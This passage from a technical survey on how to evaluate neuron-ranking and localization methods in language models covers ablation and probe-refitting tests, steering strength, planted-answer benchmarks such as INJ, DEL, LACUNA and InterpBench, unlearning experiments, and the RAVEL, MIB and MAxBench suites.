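The contrast between the two tests is weaker than it sounds, because it compares a ratio with an absolute number. For GPT-4, inserting AI values changed 1.23% of predictions and mean ablation lowered accuracy by 0.03 points, so both effects were small. For Cohere, mean ablation of the selected neurons did about 18 times as much damage as mean ablation of random sets, which is a higher ratio than the 10 for inserting AI values. Mean ablation also moves a neuron only half as far toward the other class, on average, because half of the texts were by humans and the neuron's overall mean therefore lies halfway between its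 human and AI averages.

Although these tests are interventions, they measure encoding rather than use. Blicharz and Grunwald edited the stored activations after BERT had finished, and BERT did not run again. The second probe is linear, so its score for "AI" changes by exactly

$$\Delta s = \sum_{i\in S}\theta_i\left(h_i^{\text{donor}} - h_i\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of selected neurons, $\theta_i$ is the probe's weight for neuron $i$, and $h_i^{\text{donor}}$ is the inserted value. The formula contains no part of BERT's later computation. In a running model, changing a neuron in layer 3 could also change layers 4 to 12, but here those values stay as they were. Even a neuron that no later layer reads could change the probe's prediction.

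BERT also has no built-in output that classifies a text as human or AI. To test whether a model uses particular neurons for this classification, researchers would need a model trained to do it and would have to change those neurons while it runs.

### Checking whether the information is gone

Even in a running model, an ablation may leave the information it targets in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, examined a common test in which researchers find the direction $\hat{w}$ that a probe uses, remove it from the activations and measure how well the model still performs its task:

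$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}.$$

As a simple check, Jiang trained a new probe on $h'$. The models performed tasks such as counting how deeply brackets are nested or tracking whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. In every case Jiang checked, the new probe recovered the original accuracy. For a transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after. For Mamba, a different type of sequence model, accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 0.987 before and 0.988 after.

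Jiang explains the result with an example, $h = (y, y)$, in which both coordinates contain the label $y$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, the ablation leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read the label from the second. The model fails if its later layers read the first coordinate and succeeds if they read the second. The label is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model can succeed without it.

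Amnesic probing is a better test than removing a single direction, because it keeps removing directions until no linear probe works. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their original task accuracy under this procedure, compared with less than 3% when the same number of random directions was removed. On the odd-or-even task, a pretrained Mamba lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but almost all of it after the full removal. The method detects only linear information, so a label that the model encodes nonlinearly could remain.

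The equivalent check for a neuron ranking is to ablate the top-$k$ set and train a new probe on the altered layer. If the new probe still predicts tense well, an unchanged output does not show that the model does not need tense. A changed output is still evidence that the model relied on those neurons. Jiang's objection applies when researchers also conclude that the model needs the attribute itself.

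### Strength and attribution method

An intervention of the same nominal strength can have different effects in different models. Wu and colleagues tested this by steering, which adds a direction $d$ for a concept such as Paris to a layer's activations $h$. When they added a fixed multiple of $d$, the effect appeared to grow with model size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the same multiple was a stronger intervention in some models than in others, because the length of $d$ relative to that of $h$ varied between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to model size.

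They corrected this by expressing the strength as a fraction $c$ of the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

They also chose the layer and $c$ using some of the concepts and measured the effect on the rest. Steering still worked in all five models, but the trend was no longer clear. The effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73, so a moderate increase is still possible. The original trend had depended on the units, the way they measured the output, and the fixed layer and strength, and it disappeared when they corrected any one of these.

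The effect of steering increased with $c$ and then declined as stronger shifts damaged the output. If two neuron rankings have similar curves that peak at different strengths, a comparison at a single strength can favour either one, depending on the strength chosen. Antverg and Belinkov's translation tests have this weakness because they used $\beta=8$ for every ranking. Choosing the strength separately for each ranking on held-out data would be fairer, and reporting the whole curve would show how much the choice matters.

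The attribution method can reverse a conclusion even when the intervention stays the same. Wu and colleagues ranked neurons for different languages by activation times gradient, then ablated the top neurons and found asymmetric effects across languages. When they instead ranked neurons by how much their activation magnitude differed between languages, the asymmetry reversed.

Li and Subramani's two attribution methods also selected very different neurons for the same task. The sets had an average IoU of only 0.16, so two sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. Yet both methods had an average necessity of about 0.5 under zero ablation, so an ablation test can support two rankings that largely differ.

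### What necessity and sufficiency tests license

If removing a set of neurons damages the output more than removing comparable random sets, the model depends on that set for those inputs. This conclusion applies to the set as a whole. For example, the "an" group is necessary, but the results for its subsets show that no single member is. A different set could also pass the same test.

A failed necessity test supports much weaker conclusions, because the neurons may have backups or the replacement value may have been close to their normal values, as it was for the English neurons.

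The model may also use different neurons for different examples. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Ablating the neurons that recurred across sentences did not lower accuracy. In a follow-up experiment on Gemma-2-2B, instead of neurons, they ablated features that a second network had learned. Ablating the features shared across sentences left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top features of each sentence lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20. A single ranking for the whole task can miss units like these, because each one matters in only a few sentences.

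A successful sufficiency test shows that a set of neurons can preserve the output without the other neurons that the researchers removed. Shilov and colleagues removed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, so the set is sufficient only when the attention components and all other layers keep working. Other sets may also be sufficient. For example, the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons preserve the prediction, and so do the five neurons that remain without the layer-14 neuron.

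Blicharz and Grunwald use "sufficient" in another sense, to mean that inserting values from an AI text can change the probe's prediction. The selected neurons influence the probe more than random ones do, but they rarely determine its prediction on their own, since the insertion changed it for at most about 8% of the texts.

A failed sufficiency test does not show that the neurons are irrelevant, because they may work only in combination with neurons that the test removed. Zeroing tens of thousands of neurons can also push the inputs to later layers off-distribution.

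The sufficiency and necessity tests can give different verdicts on the same top-$k$ set. Suppose a ranking places the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons first. Keeping only these two from the "an" group gives a divergence of 0.07, which is below the limit of 0.2, so the ranking would pass the sufficiency test at $k=2$. Removing them and keeping the other four gives 0.65, so it would fail the necessity test, for which Shilov and colleagues require at least 0.7.

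## Tests in which the right neurons are known

In the tests so far, researchers judge a ranking without knowing which neurons belong at the top. They can instead determine the right neurons in advance by storing a piece of information in neurons or weights they choose. They then apply a ranking method to the altered model and count how many of the chosen neurons are in the method's top-$k$ set. Researchers can also build a whole model to implement a known algorithm, so that they know the role of every part in advance.

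### Why a successful edit does not confirm a location

A common way to check where a model stores something is to edit the model there and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this check works, using whole layers instead of neurons. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, such as which country a university is in.

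One study located each fact with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores the original activations in a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. The study separately edited the MLP weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, such as Sweden for a university in Madrid.

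Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing found the fact. In layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Tests of erasing and strengthening facts gave similar results.

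They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, but they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. So a successful edit of a ranking's top neurons is weak evidence that those neurons held the information, since an edit elsewhere might have worked just as well.

### The INJ benchmark

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by planting sentences in known neurons. Their INJ benchmark relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

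$$o = \sum_i h_i\,v_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is its outgoing weight vector. Information stored in $v_i$ therefore belongs to neuron $i$. The test has five steps:

1. Take one of 156 sentences that define something new in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data are older, so the models cannot know the sentence.
2. Choose 0.1% or 1% of all outgoing weight vectors at random. GPT2-XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, so 0.1% is about 307 neurons.
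3. Train only these vectors on the sentence and freeze all other weights. Stop when the average loss is below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token (word fragment).
4. Apply a ranking method to the altered model and select its top $k$% of neurons in every layer.
5. Compute the recall, here the share of the planted neurons that the method selected.

Each sentence gets a fresh copy of the model and a new, randomly chosen set of neurons. Selecting $k$% of neurons at random gives an average recall of $k$%.

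Recall does not penalise wrong selections. If 0.1% of neurons contain the sentence and a method selects 0.5%, at least four-fifths of its selections are wrong, even if its recall is perfect.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods, each of which ranks neurons for a single sentence:

- **Zero-Out** sets one neuron at a time to zero and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing vector, $|h_i|\,\lVert v_i\rVert$, and averages the result over the sentence.
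- **Integrated gradients (IG)** raises a layer's activations gradually from zero to their actual values. It accumulates the gradient of the correct token's probability along the way and multiplies it by the neuron's activation.
- **Slimming** multiplies each neuron by a trainable number $m_i$ between 0 and 1. Training minimises the loss on the sentence plus $\lambda\sum_i |m_i|$, so only neurons that help to reproduce the sentence keep a high $m_i$.
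- **Hard Concrete** works like Slimming but pushes each multiplier close to either 0 or 1.

The last two come from network pruning, which shrinks models by removing unneeded parts. The methods' running times vary widely. On one passage with Pythia-6.9B, Activations took 0.3 seconds, Hard Concrete about a minute and Zero-Out 8.5 hours, so there are no Zero-Out results for that model.

### DEL and the results of both tests

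The companion benchmark, DEL, uses text that models memorized during ordinary training. For each of two Pythia models, Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for which the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 48 almost exactly. For GPT2-XL they found 105 passages by hand, including poems, software licences and the digits of pi.

DEL has no list of correct neurons. For each passage, Chang and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in every layer except the first and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for all the other memorized passages. A good selection erases the target passage and leaves the others intact.

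The table shows results for two models when a method selects 0.5% of neurons. The INJ columns give recall with 0.1% of neurons planted. The DEL columns give the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the target passage and on the other passages.

| Method | GPT2-XL, INJ | GPT2-XL, DEL target / others | Pythia-6.9B, INJ | Pythia-6.9B, DEL target / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 68.0% | 57.1 / 4.8 | 82.3% | 57.7 / 14.7 |
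| Slimming | 69.5% | 57.8 / 6.4 | 71.0% | 48.7 / 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 31.9% | 46.1 / 4.8 | – | – |
| IG | 29.7% | 40.8 / 3.4 | 39.6% | 32.3 / 4.9 |
| Activations | 30.6% | 29.5 / 4.7 | 59.5% | 26.8 / 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5% | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2 / 0.2 |

All five methods do far better than random choice. Without the 0.5% of neurons that Hard Concrete ranked highest, Pythia-6.9B forgot 57.7% of the target tokens on average.

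The two pruning methods found more planted neurons and erased more of the target than the other three methods in every model and at every setting. Chang and colleagues think this is because the pruning methods evaluate many neurons together. Zero-Out tests every neuron, but only one at a time, so it can miss neurons with backups, such as B and C in the four-neuron example.

The two benchmarks rank the five methods in similar but not identical orders, although Chang and colleagues report that the orders are the same. In both models in the table, Activations does better than IG on INJ and worse on DEL. In Pythia-2.8B, at the same settings, the two benchmarks give the same order for eight of the ten pairs of methods. Two random orders of five methods would agree on at least eight pairs 12% of the time. The evidence that the pruning methods rank highest is therefore stronger than the evidence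 for the order of the other methods.

One possible reason for the shift is that storing a whole sentence in very few outgoing vectors may make those vectors longer, and Activations multiplies by their length. In Pythia-6.9B, the recall of Activations was 34.0% when the sentence was planted in 0.1% of the neurons and 7.9% when it was planted in 1%, with as many neurons selected as planted. Text memorized in ordinary training may not lengthen vectors in this way. Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

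The DEL results also show that the located neurons are not specific to one passage. Removing Hard Concrete's neurons from Pythia-6.9B lowered accuracy on other memorized passages by 14.7 points, compared with 0.2 for random neurons. In GPT2-XL, the effect was largest on related texts. Removing the neurons for one mailing address also impaired recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method selects neurons that are too general, or the model uses the same neurons for related texts. DEL cannot distinguish these explanations, and INJ cannot either, because each of its altered models contains only one planted sentence.

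INJ's list of correct neurons has two weaknesses. Some of the trained vectors may contribute little to the sentence, so a method that leaves them out loses recall unfairly. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that recall was higher when they planted the sentence in fewer neurons, which makes unused vectors less likely. The model also needs neurons outside this list to produce the sentence, for example to predict common words. A method may therefore be right to rank those neurons highly, but INJ counts them as errors.

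### LACUNA

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in individual weights to test unlearning methods, which try to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. They chose these weights before training the model on the information. They object to treating the neurons found by one attribution method as the correct answer, because the score would then measure only agreement with that method.

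Boglioni and colleagues used profiles of 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, randomly chosen 5% of a model's weights. They then continued training two open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. A text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all weights. When they assigned each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models did not memorize enough.

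Three groups make up the knowledge to forget and three the knowledge to keep. After unlearning, each weight $i$ gets a score $s_i$ for how much it changed or how far it moved back toward its value before planting. The method's precision is the AUC of these scores, which is the chance that a randomly chosen weight storing knowledge to forget scores higher than a randomly chosen weight that doesn't store any. An AUC of 0.5 means the method changed both kinds of weight alike. Boglioni and colleagues computed several versions of $s_i$ and reported the highest AUC, which favours the methods under test.

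The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. OracleGrad is a control that is given the correct weights and changes only those.

| Method | Tokens of the email addresses still reproduced | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 0.915 |

The three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.516 across both models and all four kinds of personal data. SimNPO suppressed most of the target output but barely distinguished the weights that stored it from the rest. It also lowered the 7B model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points.

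Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other personal data and checked whether they leaked the forgotten profiles again. OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles for email addresses, but SimNPO was just as resistant for phone numbers and driver's licences, so precision did not help equally with every type of data.

The released models can't be used to score a neuron ranking, because the planted weights are scattered evenly over the neurons. A neuron with 10,000 weights would have about 500 in each group's 5%, give or take about 20, so no neuron stands out as the right one. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting the data in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized it about equally well. Models trained that way could be used to test neuron rankings directly.

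### Does knowing the location help?

OracleGrad's success suggests that unlearning works better when it targets the right neurons, but an earlier experiment found no such benefit. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) planted facts about fictitious authors in a random 10% of the outgoing vectors of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They applied four unlearning methods twice, once to the planted vectors and once to a different random 10%. The balance between forgetting and retention was about the same both times, with all p-values above 0.3.

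The experiments differ in two ways that may explain the apparent conflict. Boglioni and colleagues compared OracleGrad with methods that use other algorithms, so some of its lead may come from its algorithm. Lee and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the location, which better isolates the effect of location. But they measured only how much knowledge remained after unlearning and did not try to restore what was removed, so location could still affect whether the removal lasts. Applying OracleGrad's algorithm to a random set of weights and then retraining the model would test this.

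In a separate experiment without planting, Lee and colleagues unlearned facts in the top 10% of vectors according to each of three localization methods, including Activations. Random vectors gave better results than all three. Activations found planted neurons far more often than chance in INJ, so its poor unlearning result doesn't show that it cannot locate neurons. Unlearning is therefore no better than editing for validating a ranking.

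### Models built around a known algorithm

Researchers can plant a whole program in a model, not just a sentence. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". The compiled model represents each token with 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one is 1 when the token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and the last is the fraction.

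Such a model could be used to test whether a ranking method distinguishes coordinates that encode an attribute from coordinates the model uses. One of the 12 input coordinates also shows whether the token is "x", so two coordinates encode this attribute perfectly. A probe on either would reach 100% accuracy, and PROBELESS would give them the same score. But the layer that computes the fraction reads its values only from the non-input coordinate, which was made for that purpose. A ranking by what this layer uses should therefore put that coordinate first.

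Lindner and colleagues propose testing probes, gradient-based attribution and causal tracing on compiled models but leave this to later work. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) adds 121 programs and their compiled weights. Neither paper scores neuron rankings.

In compiled models, unlike trained ones, most weights and activations are zero and each variable has its own coordinates. To make more realistic models, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024, *InterpBench*) trained 86 transformers to follow known algorithms. During training they replaced a component's activations with its activations on another input. If the component had a role in the algorithm, the output had to change as the algorithm predicts; otherwise it had to stay correct for the original input.

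They used 16 of these models to compare five methods that search for the components behind a behaviour. One method, ACDC, clearly beat a version of another, subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although an earlier comparison without planted answers had been much less clear. The components were attention heads and whole MLPs, so this benchmark doesn't score neuron rankings either, though the training procedure could in principle assign roles to single neurons.

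### Does planted storage resemble natural learning?

The main objection to all these tests is that ordinary training does not store information in randomly chosen places. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes a memorized paragraph as spread over many triggers and entangled with a model's general language abilities. If so, a method that is good at finding planted sentences could still be poor at finding text memorized during ordinary training.

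The best evidence for this objection comes from Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*. They trained small models on children's stories and made them memorize 100 ordinary stories and 100 stories with random strings of tokens attached, repeating each one 128 times. They then located the neurons responsible for the memorization with pruning and with integrated gradients, and removed them.

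Removing the ordinary stories damaged the model's general performance more than removing the random strings. Integrated gradients was highly effective for the strings but less so for the stories. Ghosal and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear network, that training does not converge to a solution that keeps memorization separate from general features. Tests with cleanly separated information may therefore overstate how well a method works on natural memories.

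Forcing the information into chosen neurons can also make the other neurons depend on them. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories change only one set of neurons, the memorization neurons, and let all other text change only the rest. The model learned more slowly, and removing the memorization neurons harmed its general performance more and more as training continued.

These results affect the benchmarks differently. INJ uses ordinary sentences, so the contrast with random strings applies only to its choice of location, not its content. Its other weights are frozen and cannot come to depend on the planted ones, whereas in LACUNA they can because training on ordinary text changes all weights. Accuracy on general benchmarks stayed close to that of the original models, so planting did little visible harm, but this does not show that the storage is natural. *Entangled Representations Amplify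 Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) gives another reason for caution, reporting that models with less entangled representations achieved better trade-offs between forgetting and retention when the data and algorithms were fixed.

The DEL results are the strongest evidence against the objection, because DEL uses naturally memorized text and the pruning methods win there too. DEL might favour these methods, since they learn which neurons a model can do without while still reproducing a passage, and DEL removes neurons and checks whether the model can still reproduce it. INJ does not have this bias, because it only counts planted neurons.

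This reply supports the comparison between methods, but not the recall figures. Hard Concrete's recall of 82.3% in Pythia-6.9B does not mean that it finds 82.3% of the neurons behind a natural memory. Nobody knows how many such neurons there are, and the DEL results suggest that many of them are also used for other passages.

A more natural form of planting may be possible. Ghosal and colleagues trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters in which all texts train a shared set of neurons and each repeated text also has its own set, active only for that text. With the text-specific neurons removed, the models performed as well on new text as normally trained ones, but the gap in loss between memorized and new text closed by only a little over half. A list of these neurons would therefore be an incomplete answer key.

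### From stored sentences to attributes

Even a perfect test of stored sentences would not show which method best ranks neurons for tense. A sentence about the Gamma variant is one item for a model to recall, whereas tense applies to many verbs and the model often has to work it out from context. A method that finds the neurons behind one passage may do badly when the relevant neurons differ from sentence to sentence.

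LINEAR, GAUSSIAN and PROBELESS need many words with different labels, while the five methods in INJ need one sentence and the model's own loss or activations. Chang and colleagues tested none of these three, and INJ would be a poor test of them. It changes only outgoing weights, so the activations in the first MLP are identical before and after planting. A ranking computed from those activations alone cannot show which of these neurons now store the sentence.

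A planted test for tense would need a model trained so that chosen neurons encode the tense of every verb and the later layers rely on them. The model could also include decoys like neuron A, which encode tense but have no effect on the output. Recall of the chosen neurons would measure how well a ranking finds the neurons the model uses, and the positions of the decoys would show whether it also places neurons that only encode tense near the top.

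## Shared benchmark suites

Researchers usually test a new ranking method on models, prompts and interventions of their own choosing, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. For example, the Activations method appears in three papers. Chang and colleagues tested it, *NEAT* (2025), which ranks neurons for concepts, used it as a baseline, and Shilov and colleagues compared it with seven other scoring methods. Comparisons within a paper can still be fair. Shilov and colleagues ran all eight methods through the same interventions with the same thresholds, and added a baseline that shuffles neurons between groups within each layer. But the three papers' results do not show whether the best method in one would beat the best in another.

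A benchmark suite makes neuron ranking methods comparable by fixing the models, tasks, data splits and score. INJ, DEL and LACUNA use memorized text and invented profiles. Other suites use knowledge and skills that models learned in ordinary training.

### RAVEL: change one attribute and keep the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a suite that measures specificity directly. It covers five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The 3,552 cities each have six attributes, including country, continent and language.

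The test copies activations from one input into another. Suppose a method has selected some neurons for the attribute "continent". While the model reads "Paris is in the continent of", researchers set these neurons to the values they have on "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". If they make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", the answer should remain "French".

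The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the second entity's value. The Iso score is the share of prompts about the other attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes. The final score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}\right).$$

The Cause and Iso scores are more informative separately than as an average. If the model initially answers every prompt correctly, an intervention that changes nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1, which average to 50%. Swapping only neuron A from the four-neuron example would give this result. Swapping an entire activation vector could also score 50%, with a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0.

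Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. The one that selects single neurons, here coordinates of a layer's output, is differential binary masking (DBM). It gives each neuron a trainable number $g_i$ between 0 and 1 and mixes the activations on the two inputs $x$ and $x'$:

$$h'_i = (1-g_i)\,h_i(x) + g_i\,h_i(x').$$

Training adjusts the values $g_i$ until the model gives the answer for the second entity, with a penalty that favours small sets of neurons. The neurons whose $g_i$ ends up close to 1 are selected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on the same kind of swap but learns directions, each of which can mix all the coordinates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Huang and colleagues selected SAE features by their weights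 in an L1 probe, much as LINEAR selects neurons.

The table shows Disentangle scores for entities and for prompt wordings that did not appear in training. The multi-task versions also train on prompts whose answers should stay the same.

| Method | Unit | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | all neurons | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE with L1 probe | learned features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
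| DBM | single neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Multi-task DBM | single neurons | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | learned directions | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | learned directions | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Directions scored 4 to 12 points higher than single neurons in both versions. Moderate Cause and Iso scores can average to about 50%, so DBM's score of about 50% does not mean that its neurons do nothing. Larger sets generally raised Cause and lowered Iso across the methods, so set size also affects the comparison.

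### The tasks and models of MIB

RAVEL's published results come from one model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, widened the comparison to five models and four tasks:

- **Names:** complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- **Arithmetic:** add or subtract numbers of up to two digits.
- **Multiple choice:** pick the letter of an object's colour, which the prompt states.
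- **Science questions:** answer grade-school questions from ARC, an existing collection with an easy and a hard part.

Four of the models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 Small. Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained the fifth to carry out a known algorithm for the names task, so its correct components are known. GPT-2 Small is useful only for the names task, because it answers at most 9% of the other questions correctly.

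Every input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, such as the same question with its answers in another order. Fixing them matters because they partly define the task. In the names task, if the counterfactual replaces Mary with a random name, the test measures the model's preference for Mary over a random name rather than over John. Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results for scoring on a private test set. For the names task, the private set contains names and objects missing from the public data.

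### Scoring an ordering at every size

MIB's first track evaluates circuits. A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them that together perform a task. Most methods for finding circuits score all components or connections and keep those with the highest scores, so they produce a ranking.

To test a circuit $C$, the track sets everything outside it to its values on the counterfactual input. Let $m$ be the margin between the logits of the original correct answer and the counterfactual one. The circuit's faithfulness is

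$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's margin. Values above 1 occur when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

Instead of choosing one size, Mueller and colleagues integrate over the proportion $k$ of connections that the circuit may contain:

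$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(C_k)\rvert\,dk.$$

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and 0 is best. In practice, $f$ is measured at ten circuit sizes between 0.1% and 100%, and the points are joined with straight lines.

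Here is a small example with four sizes and two invented rankings. The integrals run from 0.1 to 1.

| Ranking | $f$ at 0.1 | $f$ at 0.2 | $f$ at 0.5 | $f$ at 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Y | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 0.19 |

For X, the CPR is $0.1\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.9 + 0.5\times1.0 = 0.84$, where each term is the width of an interval times the average faithfulness at its ends. The two curves cross between 0.1 and 0.2. With the integrals, researchers don't need to choose a size, but they still have to decide which property they want, because Y scores better on CPR and X scores better on CMD.

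The integral also gives small circuits very little weight. Sizes above 10% make up 90% of the range, and sizes below 1% make up only 1%. A ranking whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model would get a CMD of $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times0.5 = 0.75$, and random rankings score between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models. A logarithmic scale for $k$ would suit neuron rankings better, because the top few neurons matter most and a logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase in size the same weight.

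Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based attribution and trained masks did best in this track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from an open competition, in which three teams submitted eight methods for circuits. One team averaged several attribution methods and got the highest CPR in the settings it tested. For example, it scored 2.43 for GPT-2 on the names task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, a strong existing method. Another team removed connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD.

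The two scores can disagree sharply on real methods too. On multiple choice with Llama, the team that filtered connections beat EAP-IG on CPR (1.22 against 1.05) but did much worse on CMD (0.45 against 0.14). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. In the CPR comparison, the best averaging method has results for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task.

A neuron ranking could enter this track because MIB allows circuits that include only part of a component. "Neuron" here means a coordinate of any hidden vector. If a circuit contains 77 of a component's 768 neurons, each of the component's outgoing connections counts as about a tenth of a connection. But selecting a node adds all its outgoing connections, which uses up the size limit quickly. This may be one reason why node attribution patching, which scores nodes, had a CPR of at most 0.30 in seven of the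 11 combinations, when even a useless ranking should score at least about 0.25. The version that scores connections had a CPR that low in only one combination.

### Swapping the value of a variable

The second track concerns variables in an explicit account of how a model might solve a task. In the account for multiple choice, the model first finds the position of the correct answer, then looks up the letter at that position.

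Suppose one question has options labeled A to D, and the fourth is correct. A counterfactual question has options labeled W to Z, and the first is correct. If researchers copy the features for "position" from the counterfactual question into the original, the model should answer "A", the first letter of the original list. If they copy the features for "letter", it should answer "W". The score is the share of examples on which the model gives the predicted answer.

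For arithmetic, the variable is whether a one is carried to the tens column. The sum 13 + 25 has no carry, so copying the carry from 17 + 28 into it should change its answer from 38 to 48. The track also includes the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL.

The table gives results that Arad and colleagues report for the original methods. Each cell shows the average percentage over the layers tested, with the best layer in brackets. A trained DBM mask selects both the neurons and the SAE features.

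| Variable and model | Single neurons (DBM) | SAE features | Learned directions (DAS) | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) | 48 (62) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) | 47 (57) |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) | 44 (77) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) | 61 (100) |
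| Carried one, Gemma-2 | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 31 (35) | 29 (35) |
| Carried one, Llama-3.1 | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 54 (65) | 35 (45) |

Learned directions have the highest average in every case except the carried 1 in Gemma. Single neurons average 1 to 12 points higher than SAE features in all 12 combinations with results for both, though SAE features are one point ahead at the best layer in three. Mueller and colleagues therefore conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons as units for this purpose.

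The row for the answer letter shows why averaging over layers is useful. At the best layer, swapping the whole vector succeeds every time, so a method can reach 100% there without selecting neurons well.

Two later studies raised the scores of learned features. In the shared task, one team added nonlinear functions to DAS while training it. The simpler version of the team's method averaged 84% on continents in Llama, compared with 75% for DAS. But Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have. Probes that memorize have the same problem.

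In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided activation space into Gaussian regions and used these as units. Their method beat single neurons in five of six comparisons on cities, scoring 85.7% against 69.7% for continents in Gemma. On answer positions, it did slightly worse than neurons in both models. They scored their method on the validation data but copied the other methods' results from the MIB paper, so the comparison is less direct than a shared suite allows.

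### MAxBench and concepts with many values

*MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026) extends this kind of comparison to concepts that have many values. It compares ten methods on four models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using six concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years.

Each method identifies a region of activation space that is supposed to represent the concept. Appapogu and colleagues draw random points $s$ from this region and shift the model's activations toward them while it answers an unrelated prompt:

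$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,s.$$

If the region represents animals, the answers should mention animals, and different points in the region should produce answers about different animals. Exclusivity means that the region contains only the concept. A language model judges this by scoring each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept. Completeness means that the region covers the whole concept. The diversity score, also between 0 and 2, measures completeness by how evenly the answers spread over individual animals and over groups such as mammals and birds.

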